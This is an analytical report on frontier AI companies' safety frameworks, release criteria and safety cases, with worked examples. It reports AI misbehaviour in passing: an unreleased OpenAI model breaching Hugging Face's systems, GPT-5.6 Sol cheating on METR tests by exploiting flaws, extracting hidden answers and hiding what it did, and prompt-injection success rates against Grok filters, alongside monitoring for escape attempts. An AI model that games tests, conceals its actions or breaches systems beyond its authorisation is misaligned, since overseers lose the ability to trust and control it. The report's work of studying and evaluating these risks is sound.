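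Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* started with catastrophes that Meta wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and described scenarios that could lead to each. Until it had reduced the risk, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards such a scenario, or keep developing one that would "uniquely enable" it. Starting from outcomes keeps testers focused on abilities that matter for a particular harm. But whether a model "uniquely" enables something depends on what else is available, so an unchanged model could fail one year and pass the next.

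xAI wrote numbers into its policy. Its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning questions that xAI had decided they should refuse. A reviewer with the test results could say at once whether a system had passed. The reviewer would still have to ask who wrote the questions, how hard the testers tried to get around the refusals, and why 1 in 20 was low enough.

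| Approach | What the company specifies most clearly | What a reviewer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | The ability that triggers safeguards | When the safeguards are good enough |
| Harmful outcomes (Meta) | The harm, and the route to it | How much help from the model is too much |
| Numeric limits (xAI) | The pass mark for the safeguards | Whether the test reflects the harm |

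The three approaches are largely complementary because each is strongest at a different step. Companies can use outcomes to explain why an ability matters, capability levels to decide when to act, and numeric limits to test whether the safeguards work. A policy that combined all three would be considerably easier to check than one that used only a single approach.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

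In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At about the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment.

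The new measures applied mainly to the company's internal work. OpenAI required stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems for risky training and testing. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

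One of these measures is close to a checkable criterion. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could compare the time of each alarm with the time of each pause. (This is mostly a rule on means, since it governs how staff respond and sets no limit on how often a model may try to escape.)

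These events exposed a weakness in the 2025 framework. OpenAI had said in it that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. OpenAI also kept using the old ratings. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI had applied one to a model for vetted security researchers.

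It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt development. It paused many workloads involving Astra and let others continue once they met its strictest security requirements. Those requirements may have amounted to the missing "Critical standard", but the 2025 text does not describe that standard, so there is nothing to compare them with. A company can satisfy a rule of the form "halt until we have specified a standard" by specifying one, and outsiders cannot tell from the rule how demanding the standard must be.

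OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It draws on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and sorts models into three tiers. For cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers have nearly the same wording as High and Critical.

The harms behind the two sets of thresholds differ greatly in size, though. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If OpenAI had based its capability thresholds on the size of the harm, the smaller harm would presumably have produced lower thresholds. The nearly unchanged wording suggests that the link between capability and harm is loose, as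 Ziosi and colleagues also found.

Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. This release rule has the same form as NIST's inequality, with the word "acceptable" as the tolerance. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. A reviewer should ask for this document because it gives grounds for reopening a decision after launch.

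OpenAI's autumn statements move some checks to earlier in a model's life. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. The test in each review is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. These changes add points at which a model can fail, but the test is worded no more precisely than before.

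On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Companies would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to set common benchmarks. Perplexity is relatively easy to measure, which makes it attractive for a shared rule, and it might serve as a trigger for closer monitoring. But it reflects general ability and would not show whether a model can help make a weapon, so it would be a poor substitute for testing for specific dangers.

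The proposal did not change OpenAI's own policy. One of OpenAI's arguments for it was that the company had lost ground to competitors by pausing work on its most capable models in September, and that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause

Anthropic had loosened its own policy earlier in the year for a similar reason. Companies' first frameworks usually included provisions for stopping work. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared three policies and found that all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

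Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously committed the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer reported it in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

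The new version relies mainly on two kinds of document. Anthropic uses a Frontier Safety Roadmap to set out the safeguards it plans to develop, as public goals rather than binding commitments. It uses a Risk Report to assess the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards address them.

Anthropic argued mainly that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The company had also found capability thresholds harder to apply than it expected, because test results often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed one. It also doubted that a single company could put the strongest security measures in place without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

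Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is usually when competitors are close behind. The new condition releases Anthropic from the promise in that situation. The critics also feared that if there was no fixed threshold, risk could rise a little with each model without anyone ever having to act.

Anthropic is probably right that a unilateral pause might achieve little if rivals kept going. That is a reason to drop the old criterion, but it doesn't show that the replacement does the same job. Under the old rule, a model failed if it reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The roadmap contains no test that a model can fail, and a risk report holds a model back only if someone decides to act on its findings. Version 3.0 therefore relies considerably more on process and less on release criteria.

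The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had written it and was free to remove it. The company can still choose to pause, as its training delay in November 2026 showed. But its policy now makes it harder for outsiders to predict when it will pause.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Before most of these revisions, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined how far outsiders could rely on such policies. They scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit, each against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

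Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
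| Analysis and evaluation (tolerances and thresholds) | 39% | 17% |

At least one company has already adopted each practice in the composite, which is good evidence that each is feasible but weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all at once. Copying would help least with tolerances and thresholds, which determine what counts as a pass, because even the best practices combined reached only 39% in that area.

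The study found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps, including pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a launch. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so outsiders could not assess them before the danger arrived. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

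The study graded companies against a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues that combines emerging AI practice with established methods from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was in part grading companies against a scheme from its own staff.

This scoring method favours companies that write down their risk tolerances and have the formal roles found in a bank or an airline. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, for example, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company with a risk officer, an audit team and a lax release threshold could outscore one with careful launch reviews but few formal roles, because the study assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was. The study also could not establish whether companies did what they had written, and it acknowledges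 that scoring involved subjective judgement.

They also accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. They defend the yardstick by arguing that older industries learned from accidents over decades, while some AI harms could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn that way. They add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. This is a strong reason to demand written tolerances. It is less clear that every developer needs a bank's full risk-management system. The percentages are best read as a measure of how much a company has committed to on paper, so a company with twice another's score does not necessarily release models that are twice as safe.

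### A vague criterion made checkable

The following rewrite is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose Larch AI's framework originally contained this sentence: "We will not release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities unless appropriate safeguards are in place." Almost any launch could satisfy it, because Larch decides afterwards what "dangerous" and "appropriate" mean. Larch wants to prevent a wave of computer break-ins at ordinary companies by people who could not have managed them without the model's help.

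| Original wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|
| "dangerous cyber capabilities" | With its safeguards off, the model breaks into at least 5 of 20 test networks that outside specialists have built and fully updated. |
| "appropriate safeguards" | With the safeguards on, outside testers posing as attackers get working help with a break-in in at most 2 of 200 attempts, each lasting up to eight hours. |
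| "in place" | The testers use the exact model and filters that Larch plans to release, and repeat the test if Larch changes either. |
| "will not release" | If the model reaches the first limit and its safeguards miss the second, or if either test is unfinished, nobody outside Larch gets access. |
| (no wording on changes) | Larch publishes both limits before testing begins, and any change applies only to later models. |

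The eight-hour allowance matters because a filter that holds for ten minutes may not hold for a day. Counting an unfinished test as a failure removes the temptation to launch before the results are in. The last row prevents Larch from choosing its limits to fit the results.

A good score on a fixed test can still mislead, because Larch's engineers might tune the model to the 20 networks, or attackers might find a method that the testers never tried. OpenAI's preference for judging all the evidence is a reasonable response to problems like these. Larch could let its reviewers block a model that had passed, but not release one that had failed. OpenAI is already similarly cautious when it assesses abilities. Under its governance framework, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

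## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

A test shows what a model did under test conditions, but a release decision depends on how much harm the model is likely to cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows ISO 31000 in separating **model evaluations**, which are tests, from **risk evaluation**, the later comparison of an estimated risk with a limit. Between these two steps, someone has to convert the test score into an estimate of harm.

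### From a score to an estimate of harm

Turning a test score into a judgement of risk means estimating real-world ability, then the likelihood of harm, its severity and finally the residual risk. An invented example shows what each step requires. Larch AI tests whether a model will help with network break-ins, and its testers succeed in 12 of 200 attempts with the safeguards on. The table gives Larch's best estimate at each step, with low and high values it also finds plausible.

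| Step | What Larch estimates | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Testers' success rate | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Real-world ability | Real attackers' success rate compared with the testers' | Half | The same | Double |
| Likelihood | Attempts a year by people who would fail without the model | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| | *Extra break-ins a year* | *4* | *30* | *200* |
| Severity | Average damage per break-in | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
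| Residual risk | Expected damage a year | $2 million | $30 million | $400 million |

The highest figure for damage is about 200 times the lowest. This range overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because Larch is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. Very little of the spread comes from the test. If Larch ran thousands more trials and found that the testers' success rate was exactly 6%, the highest figure would still be 64 times the lowest.

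Larch's documented tolerance is 5 extra break-ins a year. The low estimate falls within it and the best estimate is six times too high, so Larch's guesses about attackers could decide the comparison. (The model would still fail Larch's separate pass mark of 2 in 200, which doesn't depend on those guesses.)

Inferring real ability from a test score is also difficult with real models. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory procedures, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives the human baseline as 22%, although xAI cautions that such baselines probably underrate specialists working in their own area. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4.6 offers "limited actionable uplift", meaning little practical extra help, to someone already trained. This could be true, since answering questions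 about a virus is much easier than growing one. But a score three times the human baseline doesn't support that conclusion, so it needs other evidence.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a score can mislead by overstating a model's ability if the model has memorised the test questions. A score can also mislead when the ability is real, because users may not know how to draw it out or what to do with the answers. Schuett and colleagues also cite research in which just reordering the answer options substantially shifted models' scores. They recommend checking scores against human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model, and against what happens after release.

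### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered used to lead straight from a score to a release decision. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December, carried the limit over from the company's policy of that August. The queries concerned biology and chemistry, and xAI had written them with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June and appears to be the latest version, no longer sets a numeric limit. It does describe the whole process of getting from a test score to a judgement of risk, whereas the 2025 version barely connected its limit to harm. xAI gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The final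 decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

This makes xAI's later statements hard to check. In the Grok 4.6 card, published that August, xAI wrote that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge. The published framework has no figures to compare the scores with, though xAI may have them internally.

The old limit was easier to check, but only if a reader knew which queries counted. In August 2025, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised xAI for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). The LessWrong edition of the post added that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the limit. xAI's later results show how much the choice of queries matters.

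| System and test | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1's input filter, restricted biology | 3% |
| The same filter, with prompt injection | 20% |
| Grok 4.1's input filter, restricted chemistry | 0% |
| The same filter, with prompt injection | 12% |
| Grok 4.6, xAI's own dangerous biology queries | 0% |
| Grok 4.6, an outside set of disguised biology tasks | 41% |

The Grok 4.1 figures come from the model card that xAI (2025) published that November. The filter was within the limit on direct requests but far outside it on prompt injections, which hide instructions in the input to override the system's own. A request that got past the filter did not necessarily get an answer, because the model could still refuse it. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, issued in April 2026 while the limit still applied, was vaguer. It described the filter as refusing "almost all" direct requests in these fields,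 which could mean 96% or 94%.

The last row of the table comes from LatchBio, an outside evaluator that hid hazards in 46 tasks resembling ordinary research. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them, the best result of any model tested. The hazard was sometimes in a mislabelled file or in the attached data, which made the test much harder than direct questions. The roughly 41% that Grok did not refuse should not be counted as a breach of xAI's limit, because xAI had already dropped that limit and it probably never covered such tasks. But a real attacker might disguise a request, so the 0% on xAI's own queries is a poor guide to how the model would respond to one.

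### What 200 queries can establish

Even with an agreed set of queries, a measured rate is only an estimate. Suppose xAI's old limit of 5% still applied and a system answered 5 of 200 restricted queries. The measured rate would be 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval (exact binomial) would run from about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

A system with a true rate of exactly 5%, which should fail, would by chance answer 5 or fewer of 200 queries about 6% of the time. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would therefore have to require 4 answers or fewer.

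xAI's wording was much more lenient. Nine answers in 200 is 4.5%, which is "less than 1 out of 20". A system with a true rate of exactly 5%, which should fail, would get 9 or fewer about 45% of the time. The limit specified neither the number of queries nor the confidence required, so in borderline cases the result would have depended heavily on luck.

A system that answers nothing can also pass too easily if the test is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no answers in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with one-sided 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 5%:

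0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59, since the chance is 5.1% with 58 trials and 4.8% with 59. A perfect result on 20 queries would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model refused 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry queries but gives no sample sizes, so a reader can't tell which failure rates this result excludes.

Passing the limit also offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

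1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

All of these calculations depend on assumptions that a reviewer should check.

- **The queries resemble real ones.** The calculations treat them as a random sample of what attackers would ask. If they are all direct questions, the result covers only direct questions.
- **The trials are independent.** If 59 queries are rewordings of ten questions, they may be worth little more than ten trials, and no answers in ten trials rules out only rates above about 26%.
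- **The chance stays the same.** Suppose instead that the system always answers 5% of questions and never answers the rest. Someone who asks one question 20 times would then succeed 5% of the time, not 64%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 64%.
- **The grader is right.** xAI used a separate model to decide whether Grok had assisted or refused in its general refusal tests. If such a grader misses some harmful answers, the measured rate is too low.

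More precise wording in a release criterion can deal with some of this. "Fewer than 1 in 20" could become "no more than 4 answers to 200 separately written queries, a quarter of them disguised". The new wording would not settle whether 5% is the right limit, and the 64% figure suggests that 5% is too high for any query where a single answer could do serious harm.

### When the scoring rule decides

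The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that this assumption did not hold when it tried to measure the **50% time horizon** of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the estimated time that people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

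METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. R&D World reported METR's time-horizon estimates from three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column of the table applies an invented criterion, under which a developer may release a model without extra safeguards only if its time horizon is below 40 hours.

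| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | Pass |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400) | Fail, but with a pass inside the interval |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Fail |

The same model running the same tasks would pass or fail depending on how its attempts were scored. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The discarded attempts included the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

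METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. As a limit on dangerous ability, however, the rule is lenient, because it lowers a model's score for getting around restrictions, and an attacker would be happy to use a model that does so. Counting every cheat as a success can instead overstate ability, since a model that copies a hidden solution has not shown that it could do the underlying task.

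Before testing, developers should therefore write down a scoring rule that suits the criterion's purpose and decide what happens if the measurement fails. Larch's rewritten policy treats an unfinished test as a failed one, and it could treat an unusable measurement the same way. The cheating should also have its own criterion, because a model that hides what it did during a test may exceed its authorisation elsewhere. Exceeding authorisation is the fault that later stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

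Changing a scoring rule can also make results hard to compare over time. xAI's 2025 framework had a second numeric limit, a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4 scored 43% and Grok 4.20 scored 27%. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9%, but xAI used a corrected version of the test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The correction sounds reasonable, but a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from the new rule rather than a more honest model.

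### Why aviation can use one in a billion

Aviation's limit is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show that an aircraft meets this limit through test flights alone. The same calculation that gives 59 trials for a rate of 5% gives about 3 billion flight hours without a failure for this limit, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete them.

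Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. The manufacturer can measure a pump's failure rate because 100,000 hours of testing and service is feasible. Engineers also look for common causes, such as a fuel leak that would disable both pumps, because multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

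This works because aviation has the data for each step. Manufacturers record how often parts fail, airlines count flight hours, and investigators establish what caused a crash.

In its December 2025 framework, xAI gave two reasons why AI differs from aerospace engineering. People use models in more ways than developers can anticipate, and most use is private, so outsiders rarely see and report misuse. Both reasons are sound, but they apply to some harms more than others. A developer can count requests and look for misuse in its own records, but its monitoring can miss some misuse, and it can't see what users do with the answers.

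The bigger difficulty is probably that safeguards against people, unlike pumps, face deliberate attempts to defeat them. Suppose a model's refusal training and a separate filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If the misses were independent, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both. But attackers look for a trick that defeats both and share it when they find one. The combined failure rate for anyone who knows the trick could then be close to 100%. A developer that multiplies the two rates is using aviation's method without the evidence of independence that justifies it.

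### Limits on ability or limits on harm

Researchers disagree about whether AI developers should still try to set limits on harm. Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 that estimates of harm are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. Larch's table illustrates the problem, since most of its uncertainty entered after the test. Schuett and colleagues distinguish a **risk threshold**, a level of probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold and from a **red line**, an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

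They concede that risk thresholds are "more principled", because limits are supposed to prevent harm. They would therefore use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and as one more piece of evidence in the developer's overall decision. They list several ways to choose a risk threshold, including adapting one from another industry, weighing harms against benefits, and surveying the public.

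Stelling and colleagues want companies to state, as a probability and a severity, the maximum risk they will accept. They argue, in part, that a company cannot avoid accepting some risk. If it doesn't write down a tolerance, it sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders then have trouble examining the choice. The same argument applies to capability thresholds. A company that requires safeguards at one level of ability but not at a slightly lower one has made a judgement about harm, whether or not it has done the calculation.

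In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the industry's cybersecurity thresholds and found that many relied only on ability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence of harm. They argue that limits should be quantitative, even where the numbers are uncertain, so that developers know when a model is getting close to one.

They also point to real attacks, which provide evidence that ability tests cannot. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. By that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Such cases are evidence about who uses models for attacks and what happens when they do, and Larch had to guess at both.

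Jackson and colleagues propose combining these kinds of evidence in **Bayesian networks**, which are diagrams of uncertain facts in which each fact has a probability that depends on the facts leading to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the analyst recalculates the others. Their example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal money or passwords. It covers how AI makes these messages more convincing, better targeted and more numerous, and how defenders use AI to stop them.

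A small invented network shows how this could work in a release decision. Larch wants there to be less than a 10% chance that its model adds more than $1 billion a year to phishing losses.

1. From its tests, Larch is 70% confident that the model can write convincing personal messages at scale.
2. If the model can, Larch puts the chance that criminals adopt it widely at 50%. If it can't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of wide adoption is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%.
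3. With wide adoption, the chance of losses above $1 billion is 20%. Without it, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is 0.38 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 0.02, or about 9%.

The model passes at first. Further tests then leave no doubt that it can write such messages, which raises the chance of adoption to 50% and the chance of large losses to 11%, so the model fails. A conventional ability test would have shown Larch that the model can write the messages, but not how this changes the expected harm.

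The example also supports Schuett and colleagues' worry. If Larch had put the chance of large losses at 15% instead of 20% in the third step, the model would still have passed after the new tests, at 8.5%. Nobody has measured the chance of large losses, and a company eager to launch could easily persuade itself that the lower figure is right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations, and they do not propose a definitive threshold.

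Both camps want an analysis of harm behind each capability threshold, and they differ mainly over how much the resulting risk estimate should count in a release decision. On present evidence, Schuett and colleagues seem right that the estimate should not be enough on its own to justify releasing a model, since changing one guess from 20% to 15% can turn a fail into a pass. But this sensitivity doesn't justify keeping the estimate private. If Larch published its network, critics could dispute a specific figure, the 20%, which a capability threshold alone wouldn't give them. Later incidents could also show whether that figure was too high or too low.

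## Deciding on internal use, release and later changes

A developer makes several decisions about a model before its public launch and more afterwards. Each requires judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but companies wrote most of their release criteria with the launch in mind.

### Six decision points

| Decision | What the developer has to settle | Do process standards apply? | Do typical release criteria apply? |
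|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Whether to start or continue training | Yes; NIST's framework covers development as well as deployment | Rarely, below the highest capability level |
| Evaluation with tools | What the model can reach during tests, and which safeguards to switch off | Yes; US agencies added specific guidance in October 2026 | Rarely |
| Internal deployment | Whether employees can use the model in their work | Yes, in general terms | Sometimes |
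| Limited access | Which outsiders get the model, and for what purposes | Yes | Yes, but the developer chooses the users |
| General release | Whether to offer the model to the public | Yes | Yes |
| Later change | Whether the earlier decision still holds after a new tool, filter or finding | Yes, through monitoring and review | Only if the criterion requires a new test |

**Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI's policies cover it only in part. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High generally needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote for its legal obligations applies to external deployment and covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk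 comes from a model getting around oversight.

Ziosi and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders also know much less about decisions on internal use than about public releases. They cite research suggesting that some companies may have hardly any rules for these decisions. This is a serious gap because companies often use their most advanced models internally first.

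OpenAI said in November 2026 that it relies mainly on isolated test environments and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of a model's **alignment** (whether it behaves as intended and responds to human oversight). For internal deployment, OpenAI loosens the isolation and relies more on the model's own behaviour. Employees can then let a model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

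OpenAI added a test for GPT-6 Astra that could stop internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, followed by a period of restricted use before Astra became widely available to staff as a coding agent. These evaluations work like a release criterion for employees, but OpenAI's account gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how hard they were to pass.

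### Who decides, and between which options

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. OpenAI wrote in its November account that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear which ones must be. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. It also reports that Google DeepMind had internal councils review and approve its response once a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

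Developers usually have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. Ziosi and colleagues list several forms of release, including gradual release, access for approved users, and hosting, in which people use the model on the developer's servers without getting a copy. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards and reassess the risk, halt the deployment, or recall a model it has already released.

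Limiting access to a model reduces risk, but a typical pass mark does not measure that reduction. If Larch AI restricted its model to security firms, the testers' success rate wouldn't change, but far fewer people could attempt what the testers did. A model that fails the test for general release might therefore still be safe enough for a small group, and Larch would need a separate criterion for that case.

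Developers also have to weigh benefits, and two methods from traditional risk management could help. One is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this rule, some risks are intolerable, some are low enough to accept, and the developer must reduce those in between wherever practicable. Suppose Larch expects 4 extra break-ins a year and its tolerance is 5. If Larch only had to stay within its tolerance, it could launch. Under ALARP, if Larch counted this risk as in between and a cheap filter would halve it, Larch would have to add the filter first.

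The other method lets an organisation accept more risk in one area if it has reduced risk by at least as much in another. This requires measuring different risks on a common scale. It is hard to say how much extra risk of a cyberattack would be acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of biological misuse, and harder still to compare either with a loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them. It isn't even clear whether one unacceptable risk should block a launch.

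### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it must be defensible and tied to a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone must still set a limit on acceptable risk.

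Suppose Larch improves its filters, and testers now succeed in 2 of 200 attempts, which meets its pass mark. A short safety case for general release might run as follows.

1. **Claim.** The release will cause at most 5 extra break-ins a year.
2. **Argument.** This holds if at most 1% of attempts succeed and people make at most 500 attempts a year.
3. **Evidence on success.** Testers succeeded in 1% of their attempts.
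4. **Evidence on attempts.** Larch estimated 500 a year from reports of past attacks.
5. **Assumptions.** Real attackers are no better than the testers, and nobody finds a trick that the testers missed.

Setting out the argument this way shows that the evidence in step 3 is too weak for the claim in step 1, a weakness that the pass mark hid. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 3.6%. At that rate, 500 attempts would cause about 18 break-ins. Larch could run more tests or make a narrower claim about a smaller group of users.

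If it chose the smaller group, its record of the decision might look like this.

| Entry | Larch's record |
|---|---|
| Subject | The exact model and filters that the testers used |
| Options | General release, access for 40 security firms, or no release |
| Recommendation | The head of safety recommends access for the 40 firms |
| Objection | One tester warns that a thief could take over a firm's account |
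| Decision | The chief executive accepts the recommendation and requires hardware keys for every login |
| Benefit | The firms can find and fix flaws before attackers use them |
| Residual risk | About 1 extra break-in a year, against a limit of 5 that Larch set before testing |
| Grounds for reopening | A new trick gets past the filters, an intruder uses an account, or Larch changes the model |

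The objection belongs in the record even though the chief executive partly overruled it. If an intruder later uses a firm's account, an investigator can see that Larch knew of the danger and judge whether hardware keys were a reasonable response.

### Objections to safety cases

Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies. Ziosi and colleagues point to a long-standing objection that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and the risks of frontier AI are arguably all three. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a confidently worded one may create a false sense of safety. There is still little guidance on how to build risk estimates into the argument.

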